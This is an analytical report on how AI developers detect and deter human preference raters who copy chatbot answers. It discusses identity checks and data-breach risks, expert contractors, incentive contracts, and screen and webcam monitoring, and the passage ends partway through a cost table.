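No published study appears to have isolated the effect of identity checks on data quality. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the audit Prolific funded, comes closest. In it, panels that recruit their own participants gave better data than marketplaces that pass on people from many suppliers, and this difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using models. But panels and marketplaces also differ in who they recruit, what they pay and how they handle bad work, so identity checks may explain only a little of the gap.

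In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Connect's participants failed the tests more than four times as often as people tested in person, which suggests that checking identity leaves much of the problem in place. A platform could measure the effect properly by requiring a random half of its raters to repeat the face check before a batch of work, then comparing the two halves' labels and dropout rates.

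The platforms discussed here don't appear to publish what they pay per check. If a document and selfie check cost $2, checking NVIDIA's 6,400 raters once would cost $12,800, or about ten cents per rating. Checking MultiPref's 227 raters would cost about one cent per label, because each rater gave far more labels. Checking every rater weekly during a six-week contract would multiply these costs by six.

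### When the documents leak

Identity checks also put raters at risk of a data breach, because someone has to store their documents. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI, has counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients. In March 2026, malware in LiteLLM, a widely used software tool, let an intruder into Mercor's systems. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 24–30 March and confirms that the intruder downloaded personal information. Mercor emailed its experts in early April to say it was investigating, but it didn't tell those affected which of their data had been taken until late June. It offered them two years of free credit monitoring.

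The size of the breach is disputed. An extortion group claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data, according to Biometric Update, but Mercor has not confirmed this. Mercor (2026) says only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that there is no evidence of fraudulent use. One lawsuit puts the number affected at more than 40,000, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data of more than 40,000 people*. Mercor's statement and the lawsuit's figure could both be true, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

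The kind of data Mercor held matters as much as the number of people affected. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions and reported allegations that the breach exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm representing some of the plaintiffs, adds background checks and tax and banking information. Mercor denies the lawsuits' claims. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta stopped working with the company after the breach.

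Hiring a specialist to check raters' identities shifts some of the risk of a data breach to the specialist but does not remove it. IDScan.net, which sells identity checks, disclosed in its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) that an intruder had access to part of its systems for five months. The data at risk may include names, dates of birth, and passport and driver's license numbers.

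Raters whose selfies leak can't change their faces the way they could change a stolen password. Criminals can also use leaked documents and selfies to open accounts in other people's names, so a breach at one annotation company could help fraudsters pass the identity checks at another.

The safest approach is to delete the images after the check and keep only the result, but the platform then can't recognize a banned person who returns or an existing rater who opens a second account. It could keep an encrypted document number, which would expose much less in a breach than passport images would, but this wouldn't catch someone who used a different document. Repeated face checks also require a stored picture or face template for comparison, so a developer that wants to confirm every week who is at the keyboard has to keep the data that would harm raters most if it leaked.

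## Expert raters: the OpenAI contractors dismissed for using AI

An identity check can confirm who a rater is without ensuring that the rater does the work themselves. Some developers therefore hire experts, hoping that people who know the subject will need a chatbot less and have more to lose by using one. The best-documented case is discouraging, because some of OpenAI's expert contractors were dismissed for using AI.

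### Why experts might be less tempted

A chemist can compare two explanations of a reaction without asking a chatbot, and may notice an error that the chatbot would miss. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA knew of no evidence on how well a language model acting as a specialist gives preference feedback compared with a real specialist. They did point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models. This suggests that the companies value specialists' labels, but it doesn't show that the specialists work unaided.

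A developer can ask experts for proof of a degree or a job, but this helps only if somebody checks it, and a former manager at Scale AI said nobody had. An unchecked claim of expertise is weak evidence of skill. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Local students got 80.8% right, more than crowdworkers who had described themselves as experts in English.

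Experts can also earn far more than ordinary raters. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour or more for work that attracts programmers, lawyers and investment bankers. But AlgorithmWatch found British job advertisements from Outlier that offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour, with possibly even lower pay during onboarding.

Many experts also judge answers outside their own field. A journalist who rated Meta's chatbot through Outlier told Nieman Lab that the conversations often turned to literature, mathematics and health, and that she looked up anything scientific. She may well be better than most people at checking facts, but on mathematics questions she is an educated layperson.

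Concern for reputation probably deters expert raters from cheating less than it would in their ordinary jobs. Rating work is confidential, so a lawyer who loses a contract for copying from a chatbot may never have to tell another lawyer why. Even experts who work among their peers sometimes break the rules. The hidden phrases at the ICML conference revealed language model use in at least about 1% of the reviews by researchers who had promised to avoid it.

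Expert work can also make cheating more rewarding. The professionals in OpenAI's GDPval test took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time. An expert paid by the task could save well over an hour by copying a chatbot's verdict.

### The dismissals

In September 2026, Cox obtained internal documents about OpenAI's rating work and interviewed three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor, the recruiting company whose data breach the previous section described. According to one document, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors interviewed said people had lost their work for using AI. One of them said it happened "all the time" and that AI use was "pretty much the one thing" that would get someone removed immediately.

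One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job.

Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Cox.

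The documents and interviews are good evidence that the ban exists and that contractors break it, but they don't show how many do. The contractor who described frequent dismissals said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 10%. The number of dismissals also depends on how closely reviewers check. Mercor calls its contractors experts, but Cox doesn't report the dismissed people's qualifications, so the case is better evidence about selective recruitment and strict contracts than about subject expertise.

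A contractor who pastes work from these projects into another company's chatbot can also expose ChatGPT users' personal information. In Project Lily, contractors read real conversations, and Cox reported that the page sometimes included a summary of what the user had previously asked about and where they might live. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal information from the conversations but acknowledges that it misses some, which the other company would then receive.

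### Reviewers instead of detectors

OpenAI's projects rely on contractors who review other contractors' work to catch AI use. According to a leaked document, these reviewers may not use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation, to review work or write feedback. They also may not use GPTZero or any other detector, because detectors "are not reliable". They should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and should never tell a rater what made them suspicious.

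The ban on AI for reviewers makes sense. A reviewer who asked a chatbot whether a critique was good would bring a model's preferences back into the process, and raters who wanted good reviews would learn to match those preferences. The rule is harder on reviewers who write in a second language, since they can't use AI to make their feedback clear to others.

The ban on detectors is also reasonable, given how often they misjudge short explanations. But reviewers have to look for some of the same signs of AI use. Cox lists repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and very quick work. Some people write with repetitive words and many dashes without using AI. Speed is a doubtful sign too, because the people suspected of using models in the drone survey took longer than the others. A developer can measure a detector's error rates on text known to be human. Reviewers need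 to be tested the same way, and Cox's account doesn't mention such a test.

A good reviewer can notice things that a style detector can't, such as a critique that praises a paragraph that isn't in the answer, or a rater whose last 20 critiques make the same three points in the same order. These are better reasons for suspicion than a dash, but the reviewer needs written critiques to find them. If a rater only clicks a label, the reviewer can check little besides how long the rater took and whether the choice seems sensible, and a choice copied from a language model usually seems sensible.

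Following the advice to judge the overall pattern can greatly reduce the number of honest raters flagged. In the small 2023 test described earlier, students recognized 73% of AI texts but also flagged 21% of human ones. Suppose reviewers were equally accurate, and 1,000 of 10,000 raters used AI. If the reviewers judged each rater by one text, they would flag 730 AI users and 1,890 honest raters. If they read five texts from each rater and acted only when at least four looked like AI, they would flag about 591 AI users and 73 honest raters.

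| Rule | AI users flagged, of 1,000 | Honest raters flagged, of 9,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspicious text | 730 | 1,890 | 28% |
| At least four suspicious texts out of five | 591 | 73 | 89% |

This assumes that the five judgments are independent, which they aren't. If a rater's formal English makes one text look artificial, it will probably do the same to the next four. In the worst case, a reviewer always reaches the same verdict on all five texts, so reading more than one doesn't help. A pattern is much better evidence when it combines different kinds of signs, such as a critique that doesn't fit the answers and a log entry for the rater pasting it.

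### The wrongly accused

According to the document, the checks are secret because raters who know what reviewers look for can hide AI use more easily. The university audit of survey platforms supports this. The only expert-built agent that was never caught came from a designer who knew the tests and could practice against them.

Secrecy also prevents an honest rater from answering the accusation. A rater told only that their work lacked "authenticity" can't explain that they have always used dashes, or that they finished quickly because they had seen a nearly identical prompt that morning. The rater is usually best placed to spot a mistake, so without their explanation, reviewers may never learn that they made one.

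Asking other reviewers doesn't solve this, because they don't know who wrote the text either. Contractors often post an example in a Slack channel and ask whether it is AI, and one told Cox that "usually the answer is yes". That answer may usually be right, since people post examples that already look suspicious. But if reviewers share a mistaken belief about how AI writes, asking each other will make them more confident in it.

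A developer could give accused raters a hearing without disclosing its detection methods by showing them a few of their own comparisons, including some that raised no suspicion, and asking them to explain their choices. A second reviewer who hadn't seen the first verdict could then decide. An honest expert should usually be able to explain why one proof is better than another, although after two weeks and 300 comparisons they may not remember any particular one. A fluent explanation doesn't prove that the original label was honest, so the hearing would be better at clearing innocent raters than at identifying those who used AI.

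If the call took 15 minutes and both people earned $100 an hour, it would cost $50. Calling all 664 raters flagged under the stricter rule above would cost about $33,000. That is small for a project with 10,000 contractors, and replacing an expert who did nothing wrong could easily cost more than $50.

### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and didn't mention using AI. This person either paid no attention and chose at random, or deliberately chose the worst answer. They said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", but doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating.

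The two habits do different amounts of damage. Suppose a share p of honest raters prefers the better of two answers, so that its lead is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If a share w of all raters chooses at random, the lead shrinks to:

(1 − w) × (2p − 1)

If the same share instead chooses the opposite of what an honest rater would, the lead shrinks to:

(1 − 2w) × (2p − 1)

If 80% of honest raters prefer the better answer, it leads by 60 percentage points. The lead falls to 54 points if 10% of raters click at random, and to 48 if that 10% deliberately reverse their labels, because each saboteur also cancels out an honest rater.

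This person could truthfully sign a promise not to use AI, and neither a text detector nor a paste log would find anything. The developer would have got better labels if this person had copied them from a chatbot.

Checks that do little to catch copying are good at catching raters who choose the worse answer. A pair in which one answer is plainly terrible will expose them. The scoring method that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref would also help. In the earlier worked example, where an honest rater scored 0.155 and a copier zero, someone who reversed every honest choice would score −0.155. A developer that checks only for AI use could still miss this kind of rater, particularly if it buys only one label per comparison.

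### Are expert labels better?

NVIDIA's dataset seems to offer a direct comparison, because its science raters needed a relevant degree and its code raters needed experience as software engineers, while its general raters faced a lower bar. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

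Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weighted version used here counts a large disagreement much more than a small one. Weighted kappa was 0.896 for the general raters, 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, so the specialists agreed with each other about as much as the general raters did.

These figures don't rule out an effect of expertise. The team calculated them after filtering out the ratings and comparisons with the most disagreement, which would raise agreement in any group. The specialists also judged different prompts, and the code answers were longer. If the specialists' comparisons were harder, equal agreement could reflect greater skill.

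MultiPref is a fairer test, because experts and ordinary raters judged the same comparisons. Its experts disagreed about half the time, and the models Jha tested matched the experts' labels slightly less often than they matched the ordinary raters' labels. Experts may have noticed things that the models and the other raters missed, or their labels may have been noisier. Agreement rates can't show which explanation is right, because an expert who secretly copied GPT-4 could have looked more reliable than an honest one.

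Where answers are more clearly right or wrong, experts sometimes look much better. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had German speakers from Prolific label TikTok content for hate speech. The crowdworkers' average kappa with each other was 0.47, but an expert's average kappa with them was 0.65. In a simple model where the expert is always right and the crowdworkers make independent mistakes, kappa between two crowdworkers is the square of their kappa with the expert. That would be 0.65², or 0.42, which is roughly the observed 0.47.

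A chatbot would produce the same numbers if it always gave the answer that the crowd's mistakes were scattered around. High agreement shows that someone is good at predicting other people's labels, but not whether the skill is their own. The numbers also come from only one expert.

None of these comparisons shows whether experts use models less often. NVIDIA prohibited its raters from using language models, but that doesn't show how often they used them anyway. ICML's minimum of 1% is the closest we have to a rate for experts, but the conditions were unusual because the reviewers were judging their own research community.

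### What an expert label costs

In NVIDIA's dataset, a conversation and its two answers average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. If reading them and writing a short rationale takes five minutes, a label costs $1.42 from a rater earning $17 an hour and $12.50 from one earning $150. Three labels for each of the 40,476 comparisons would cost about $172,000 at the lower rate and $1.5 million at the higher one, before the vendor's fee. A single judgment on a task like GDPval's, at 109 minutes, would cost more than $270 at the higher rate.

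Discarded work can also make ordinary labels cost more than their advertised price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost per 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The local students cost $68.75 per 100. The paper reports a lower cost per 100 correct answers for the crowdworkers, at $59.82, but that figure can't include the discarded work because it is less than the cost of 100 usable answers, right or wrong. At 80.8% accuracy, the students cost about $85 per 100 correct answers, so they were cheaper once the discarded work is counted.

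Crowdworkers are much faster to hire. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), they finished each study within two days, at about £0.41 for an example labeled three times. Students working for course credit took several weeks. An expert needed only several hours, but was correcting existing labels. The paper warns that expert annotation from scratch would be expensive and hard to staff at scale. A developer could compromise by sending experts only the comparisons where ordinary raters disagree or a mistake would be serious.

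### In-house teams

The closest alternative to hiring experts through a vendor is to employ raters directly. An in-house rater can ask a colleague when a guideline is unclear, and a manager who sees the same person's work for months can learn how they normally write and judge. Salaried raters also don't earn more by rushing through tasks, and renting out their accounts is much harder because their colleagues know them.

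Wang and colleagues say that top AI companies hire specialists both directly and through vendors, but don't give the size of any in-house team. Not everyone recruited directly is an expert. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Darius Osborne, a recent journalism graduate whom Meta recruited as a data labeling analyst after he had struggled to find an entry-level reporting job. His work included checking whether AI-generated videos and prompts met quality standards.

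A fairly small team could produce a large dataset. If each rating takes five minutes, the roughly 121,000 ratings NVIDIA kept represent about 10,100 hours of work. Forty-two people working 40 hours a week could do that in six weeks. If each person cost the employer $50 an hour, including taxes and office space, the total would be about $506,000, close to Lambert's figure for a smaller vendor contract.

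Such a team would also make copying easier to find. In the earlier example, statistical scoring needed about 180 labels per rater to separate honest people from copiers reliably. NVIDIA's 6,400 raters supplied an average of 19 of the retained ratings each, while each member of the 42-person team would supply about 2,900. But each member would also supply more than 2% of the data, so one person's dislike of long answers could noticeably affect the chatbot. Forty-two people also can't represent the public, especially if they all live near the same office.

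There is little evidence that in-house data are cleaner. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the researchers who labeled political texts agreed with each other more than crowdworkers agreed with them, even though the crowdworkers' page blocked pasting and included bot checks. That is encouraging for small teams who know the rules well, but the researchers had the advantage of applying their own instructions, and they weren't labeling for a wage.

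Employees can get bored too, and those at an AI company probably have easy access to a very good chatbot. A developer could test whether employing raters directly reduces chatbot use by giving its own staff and a vendor's experts the same comparisons, with the same hidden instructions. It should also ask some people in each group to explain their choices aloud, since neither the hidden instructions nor an agreement score would catch someone who consults a chatbot on a phone.

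## Paying for honest labels: a contract model for preference annotators

Salaried raters gain little by rushing, but many raters are paid per task, and the terms of that pay partly determine whether copying from a chatbot is worthwhile for them.

Suppose a rater earns $1.50 per comparison. An honest judgment takes five minutes, so honest work pays $18 an hour. Copying a chatbot's choice takes one minute, which saves 400 minutes over 100 comparisons. If the rater can spend that time on other work at $18 an hour, the time saved is worth $120.

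Honest raters sometimes fail checks too, so the risk that matters is how much copying raises the chance of failing. Copying stops paying when:

(chance of failing if copying − chance of failing if honest) × loss from failing > value of the time saved

If the rater can lose only a $50 bonus, copying is profitable even when the check catches every copier. If the rater can lose $200, copying has to raise the chance of failing the check by 60 percentage points to become unprofitable. The statistical score tested on MultiPref would catch about 43% of cheaters and flag 5% of honest raters, a difference of 38 points. With that score, the loss would have to exceed $316 to make copying unprofitable, which is about twice what the rater earns for the whole batch.

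The contract model treats raters as purely self-interested, but many aren't. About two thirds of the Prolific workers in the summarization experiment wrote their own summaries when nothing stopped them from using a language model.

### Two ways to measure care

*How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, works out a contract for preference raters. In their model, a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and labels the rest at random. Raising η takes more effort, and each further increase takes at least as much extra effort as the last. The company wants a high η but can't observe it, so it has to base pay on something it can measure.

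It could compare the rater's labels with an expert's. The chance that they agree is:

(1 + c × η) / 2

Here c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), where p is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer and q is the probability that the expert does. If both are 75% on every comparison, c is 0.25. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons agrees 60% of the time.

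Detecting such a small difference takes many labels. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal inspector would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of the four preference datasets they used. At $12.50 per expert label, 300 checks would cost $3,750 per rater. They point out that a company with that budget could hire the experts to do the rating.

They propose showing raters some comparisons twice instead. The chance that the two labels match is:

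½ + η × (1 − δ) / 2

The number δ allows for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. Liu and colleagues mostly set it at 0.02, so a fully careful rater matches 99% of the time and one who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons matches 89% of the time. With 50 repeats and a limit of two mismatches, about 1% of the careful raters would fail and 8% of the less careful ones would pass. At $1.50 each, the repeats would cost $75 per rater. They don't penalize unusual preferences, because the company compares each rater's answers only with their own earlier ones.

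Real people seem much less consistent than this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the option to answer "about the same" makes matches rarer than in a forced choice. But if careful raters match only 68% of the time, δ is 0.64, and the rater who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons matches 64% of the time. Telling these two kinds of rater apart with a 5% error rate in each direction would take roughly 1,900 repeats.

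### Bonuses and proportional pay

Liu and colleagues analyze two contracts. One pays a fixed bonus if enough of the repeated labels match, and the other raises pay in proportion to the share that match. They compare each with an ideal in which the company can see how careful the rater is. With n repeats, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to:

- 1 / √(n log n) for the bonus
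- 1 / n for proportional pay

They also prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 repeats to 400 cuts the shortfall by about 75% under proportional pay and about 56% under the bonus.

A bonus does worse because raters get either all of it or none, depending on whether they reach a threshold. With more repeats, raters can tell more precisely how little care will still earn the bonus, and they cut back to just above that level. Some then miss the bonus through bad luck. People dislike this risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it.

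Liu and colleagues tested the contracts only in simulations. In one, an algorithm tried 30 bonus contracts over 1,500 rounds and ended up earning 99.6% of what the best of them would have earned. Each round used 100 repeated comparisons, so the same search with real raters would take 150,000, more than all the ratings NVIDIA kept.

In a follow-up with real raters, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were checks, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the raters, the checks looked like any other comparison. In this group, those who passed chose the expected answer in 92.2% of the remaining comparisons, against 81.1% for those who failed. For the other raters, each check contained an instruction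 to pick a particular response, and the gap was smaller (90.3% against 83.3%). Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

### Why the repeat test may reward copying

In this contract model, a careless rater chooses labels at random, which makes them inconsistent. A rater who copies from a chatbot may be more consistent than an honest one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites tests in which language models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time with randomness turned off, and as little as 70% with it turned up.

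With δ at 0.02, the formula estimates care at 92% for a copier whose labels match 95% of the time, and at 37% for an honest rater whose labels match 68% of the time. The best bonus contract in the simulation required 85% of labels to match. Over 100 repeats, the copier would almost always earn that bonus and the honest rater almost never would, so a bigger bonus makes copying more attractive.

Swapping the order of the two answers when a comparison is repeated would help a little. It would catch raters who always click the first answer, and some who use a model, because some models change their choice when the order changes. But raters can use the models least prone to this. Of the 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested, the worst favored one position by 19 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6 favored one by no more than half a point. A rater who always picks the longer answer would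 also pass the check without reading either answer.

The checks in the Prolific experiment have a similar weakness. The researchers chose comparisons where a reward model's confidence was above 99.99%, and a good chatbot would probably get those right too.

### Checks that a copier would fail

The company could fix this by paying for information that a chatbot's label doesn't contain. It could base a bonus on the score that subtracts the information a chatbot's label already provides. A simpler option is to use check comparisons on which the leading chatbots pick one answer and most supervised people pick the other.

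*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han, 2026) gives some reason to think that one set of checks could work against several chatbots. Five models judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and disagreed with the same human votes far more often than if their disagreements had been independent. Each comparison had only one vote, so eccentric voters may explain some of the shared disagreements. A developer would therefore need labels from several supervised people for each check.

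Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest raters side with the supervised people on 70% of these checks and copiers on 30%. If raters must side with them on at least nine of 20 checks to pass, about 0.5% of honest raters and 89% of copiers would fail. In the opening example, a loss of about $136 would then be enough to make copying unprofitable.

Some honest people whose tastes resemble a chatbot's would fail the check. Someone who sides with the supervised people only half the time has a 25% chance of failing. A rater clicking at random has the same chance, so the company would still need ordinary checks to catch carelessness. It could keep the repeat test for this, with a pass mark that careful people can reach.

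Economic theory gives some support to checking raters against trusted labels. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) considers raters who can all report the same easily obtained clue instead of doing the work. It proves that simple spot checks then need fewer trusted labels than schemes that combine spot checks with the peer-prediction methods known at the time. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) notes that the proof assumes everyone's clue is identical, and that researchers have since designed methods to resist such clues. Raters who use different chatbots have similar but not identical clues, so the result doesn't rule out the newer scoring methods.

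### Pay, timers and unpaid time

Higher pay is a plausible remedy because it gives raters more to lose, but it works only if the company can catch those who copy from a language model. Suppose a rater could earn $15 an hour elsewhere. If the job pays $18 an hour, dismissal costs the rater $3 for every hour of lost work. If it pays $36, dismissal costs $21 an hour, seven times as much, while the time saved by copying is worth only twice as much.

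There is little evidence that pay affects whether annotators use AI. Velutharambath and colleagues received 127 comments from researchers on how AI affects crowdsourced data. Two of the comments linked lower AI use to good incentives such as fair pay, meaningful tasks or enough time, but these were opinions, not measurements. Pay is clearly not the only influence, since the drone survey paid the same on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and got very different results.

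Timers can make honest work unprofitable. Workers on Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that their pay fell once a task ran over its allotted time, and that on some projects they earned nothing if they also used up the overtime. One American teacher with a PhD spent two hours on a document and stood to earn nothing because of an error flag they could not clear. In the opening example, if the task paid nothing after three minutes, a rater who spent five minutes on a comparison would earn nothing, while a copier would earn the full $1.50.

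The problem seems to be common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those who worked to an estimated task time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union has an interest in publicizing bad conditions, but the complaint matches what AlgorithmWatch heard from workers. Neither source measured whether raters under time pressure use chatbots more, though they probably do. A developer could time some careful raters and set the limit well above their average.

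Workers also spend unpaid time waiting between tasks. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for work, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Eight additional unpaid hours would reduce that hourly wage to $11.76.

Waiting for work could make raters more or less likely to copy. Finishing early earns a rater nothing if no more tasks are available, but when raters compete for a limited batch, those who finish first get more of it. One Outlier worker in Portugal described emails at 1 a.m. announcing tasks that were gone by morning. Raters who rarely get work also lose less if the company closes their accounts.

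Training is also often unpaid. A British literature student told AlgorithmWatch that he had done 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training for Outlier, so his $15 hourly rate was effectively $11.25. In the union survey, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Raters who don't understand a task have an obvious reason to ask a chatbot, and Prolific participants have said they did so because instructions were unclear. Two hours of paid training at $15 an hour would cost $30 per rater, or $192,000 for a pool the size of NVIDIA's. The training would probably improve honest labels too, so the company wouldn't have to justify the whole cost by reduced copying.

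### Warnings, pledges and dismissal

Warnings have the best evidence of these measures, because the direct request in the randomized Prolific experiment modestly reduced model use. Velutharambath and colleagues caution that a warning might also give people the idea of using a model, but in the Prolific experiment any such effect was evidently smaller than the deterrent effect. An unenforced warning may become less effective after raters have spent a few weeks on a project.

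The evidence for honesty pledges is weaker. The drone survey tested a pledge on too few people to show an effect. Some ICML reviewers used a model after pledging not to, but nobody knows how many more would have done so without the pledge.

A pledge is still worth having because it can show raters what the rule covers, and signing it takes a few seconds per batch. "I did not use AI" is vague, since a rater may not count a grammar checker or the AI summary above some search results. A better pledge would be "I chose between these answers myself and did not ask an AI system which was better", with a separate line on translation and help with wording. A strict ban on translation tools would exclude some second-language raters or push them into signing something untrue.

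Contracts like Mercor's add the threat of dismissal. Suppose a rater has four weeks of work left, at 29 hours a week and $18 an hour. If they can't find other work, dismissal costs them $2,088, so copying 100 comparisons stops being profitable once it raises the chance of dismissal by six percentage points. If they could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, dismissal costs them $348 and the threshold is 34 points. For someone who can replace the account for $150, the threshold is 80 points.

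The OpenAI dismissals don't show how many people the threat of dismissal deterred. It should work best on raters who expect to keep the job, and least well in the last days of a contract, when they have little future work to lose. Withholding part of their pay until the final checks are complete would still give them something to lose. But some Outlier workers already report suspensions without pay, and raters who expect to lose their money regardless have less reason to work honestly.

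## Monitoring software, supervised sessions and the laws that limit them

The threat of dismissal deters raters only if the company can find out who copied from a chatbot. Page logs and scoring methods can provide only indirect evidence of copying. A company can instead watch the rater's whole screen, or watch the rater. This kind of monitoring is more direct but much more intrusive, and the law limits it in many places.

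### Time trackers

Mercor, which recruited some of the contractors on OpenAI's rating projects, monitors its contractors with a program called Insightful. While a contractor's timer is running, the program records working time and activity and takes a few screenshots an hour. Mercor reviews these records for idle time, work done by someone other than the person it hired, and misuse of language models. It can reverse payments, remove people from projects or suspend their accounts.

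Mercor promises that Insightful won't access personal files or applications as long as contractors don't open them while the timer is running. Contractors therefore have to protect their own privacy, often on a computer they also use for email. A doctor's message that appears while the timer is running could end up in a screenshot. Since 17 July 2026, Mercor has also blocked VPNs and proxies. It grants no individual exceptions, even for iCloud Private Relay, a privacy feature that many Apple subscribers have on by default. The block should stop some people who rent accounts from abroad, but perhaps not those who use a residential proxy.

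*Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling*, a case study by the monitoring software maker Insightful, credits the company's software with preventing fraud that could cost Mercor up to $9 million a week. That is about $300 a week for each of 30,000 contractors. The case study doesn't explain the calculation or give a figure for AI use. The fraud it describes is mostly billing for hours that nobody worked, which the software detects through signs such as a device that jiggles the mouse.

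Contractors can also turn the tracker off. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of the Verge and New York Magazine feature *You Could Be Next*, draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. One, a retail expert, had to write requests that a chatbot would fail. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder for them, and used another chatbot to make it sound more human.

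Another worker, a screenwriter, turned the tracker off to read instructions and kept working unpaid when he went over the time limit, because he feared losing his place on the project. The software could dock his pay for time it classified as unproductive, and it prompted him to confirm he was still working if he typed nothing for a few minutes. Such unpaid work makes tasks look quicker than they are, so if managers set time limits from the logs, honest workers will find them even harder to meet.

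Most raters use their own computers, which makes tracking software harder to accept. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly ordered staff to install a tracker called Hubstaff on their personal devices, then backed down after a backlash in which at least one employee threatened to resign (Stephens, 2025, *Musk's AI firm U-turns on personal device monitoring policy*). A company could supply computers instead, but $400 laptops for NVIDIA's 6,400 raters would cost about $2.6 million.

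### What a few screenshots can catch

Suppose a tracker takes six screenshots an hour at random times, and a rater has a chatbot on screen for 20 seconds of every five-minute comparison, or a fifteenth of the time. The chance that at least one of n screenshots shows the chatbot is:

1 − (14/15)ⁿ

The chance that a screenshot shows the chatbot is 34% after an hour and 96% after an eight-hour day. For a rater who consults it on only one comparison in ten, the chance is 27% over the day and 80% over a five-day week. Screenshots are therefore quite good at catching habitual copying on the monitored screen, even when the rater only clicks a label, but they don't catch a rater who uses a phone.

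Someone also has to review the screenshots. At six screenshots an hour, ten thousand raters working eight hours a day would produce 480,000 a day, which would take about 667 hours to review at five seconds each. A program could sort them first, but it would make mistakes. For example, it could flag an honest rater who sees an AI summary above the search results while checking a fact, or one who asks a chatbot for a recipe during a break.

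### Locked browsers, webcams and supervised rooms

A locked browser, like those used in online exams, fills the screen and prevents people from opening other windows during a task. It would stop most copying on the same computer, but raters could still use a second device. It would also stop them from running code or looking up facts, unless the developer built those tools into the page.

Webcam proctoring records the rater's face and often the room and its sounds. Software or a human proctor then looks for signs of cheating, such as a second person or frequent glances away from the screen. A phone propped beside the monitor may be out of view, and glancing at it looks much like glancing at notes. A second camera behind the rater would help, but it would film more of the rater's home and perhaps other people who live there.

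Rilla and colleagues suggest spoken answers, webcam responses or live sessions on Zoom. For preference data, a rater on a live call could explain each choice as they make it. This would make secret copying awkward, though the rater could still read a chatbot's answer off a second screen. Rilla and colleagues describe recording as effective but report no measurement of its effect, and they warn about privacy.

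The best way to stop raters from using a second device is to have them work in a room where a supervisor collects phones at the door. Raters then have to live nearby and travel there, so the developer loses much of the variety of raters that online recruitment offers.

No published study appears to have measured how much any of these arrangements reduces model use among preference raters. In the university audit of survey platforms, people tested in person rarely failed, but the researchers chose the tests partly for that reason.

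Exams provide indirect evidence on whether supervision works. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 49 studies and found that unsupervised people scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The gap was smaller on tests whose answers are hard to find online, as expected if people were looking them up. If cheating raised a score by one standard deviation, this gap would mean about one person in five had cheated. The studies predate ChatGPT, and exams have correct answers, which preference judgments often lack, so the results show only that supervision probably reduces forbidden help in general.

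### What supervision costs

The table uses illustrative prices. It assumes that supervisors and reviewers earn $20 an hour, that a rater makes 12 comparisons an hour, and that a tracker costs $10 a month for someone who works 29 hours a week.

| Arrangement | Added cost per hour of rating | Added cost per label |
|---|---|---|
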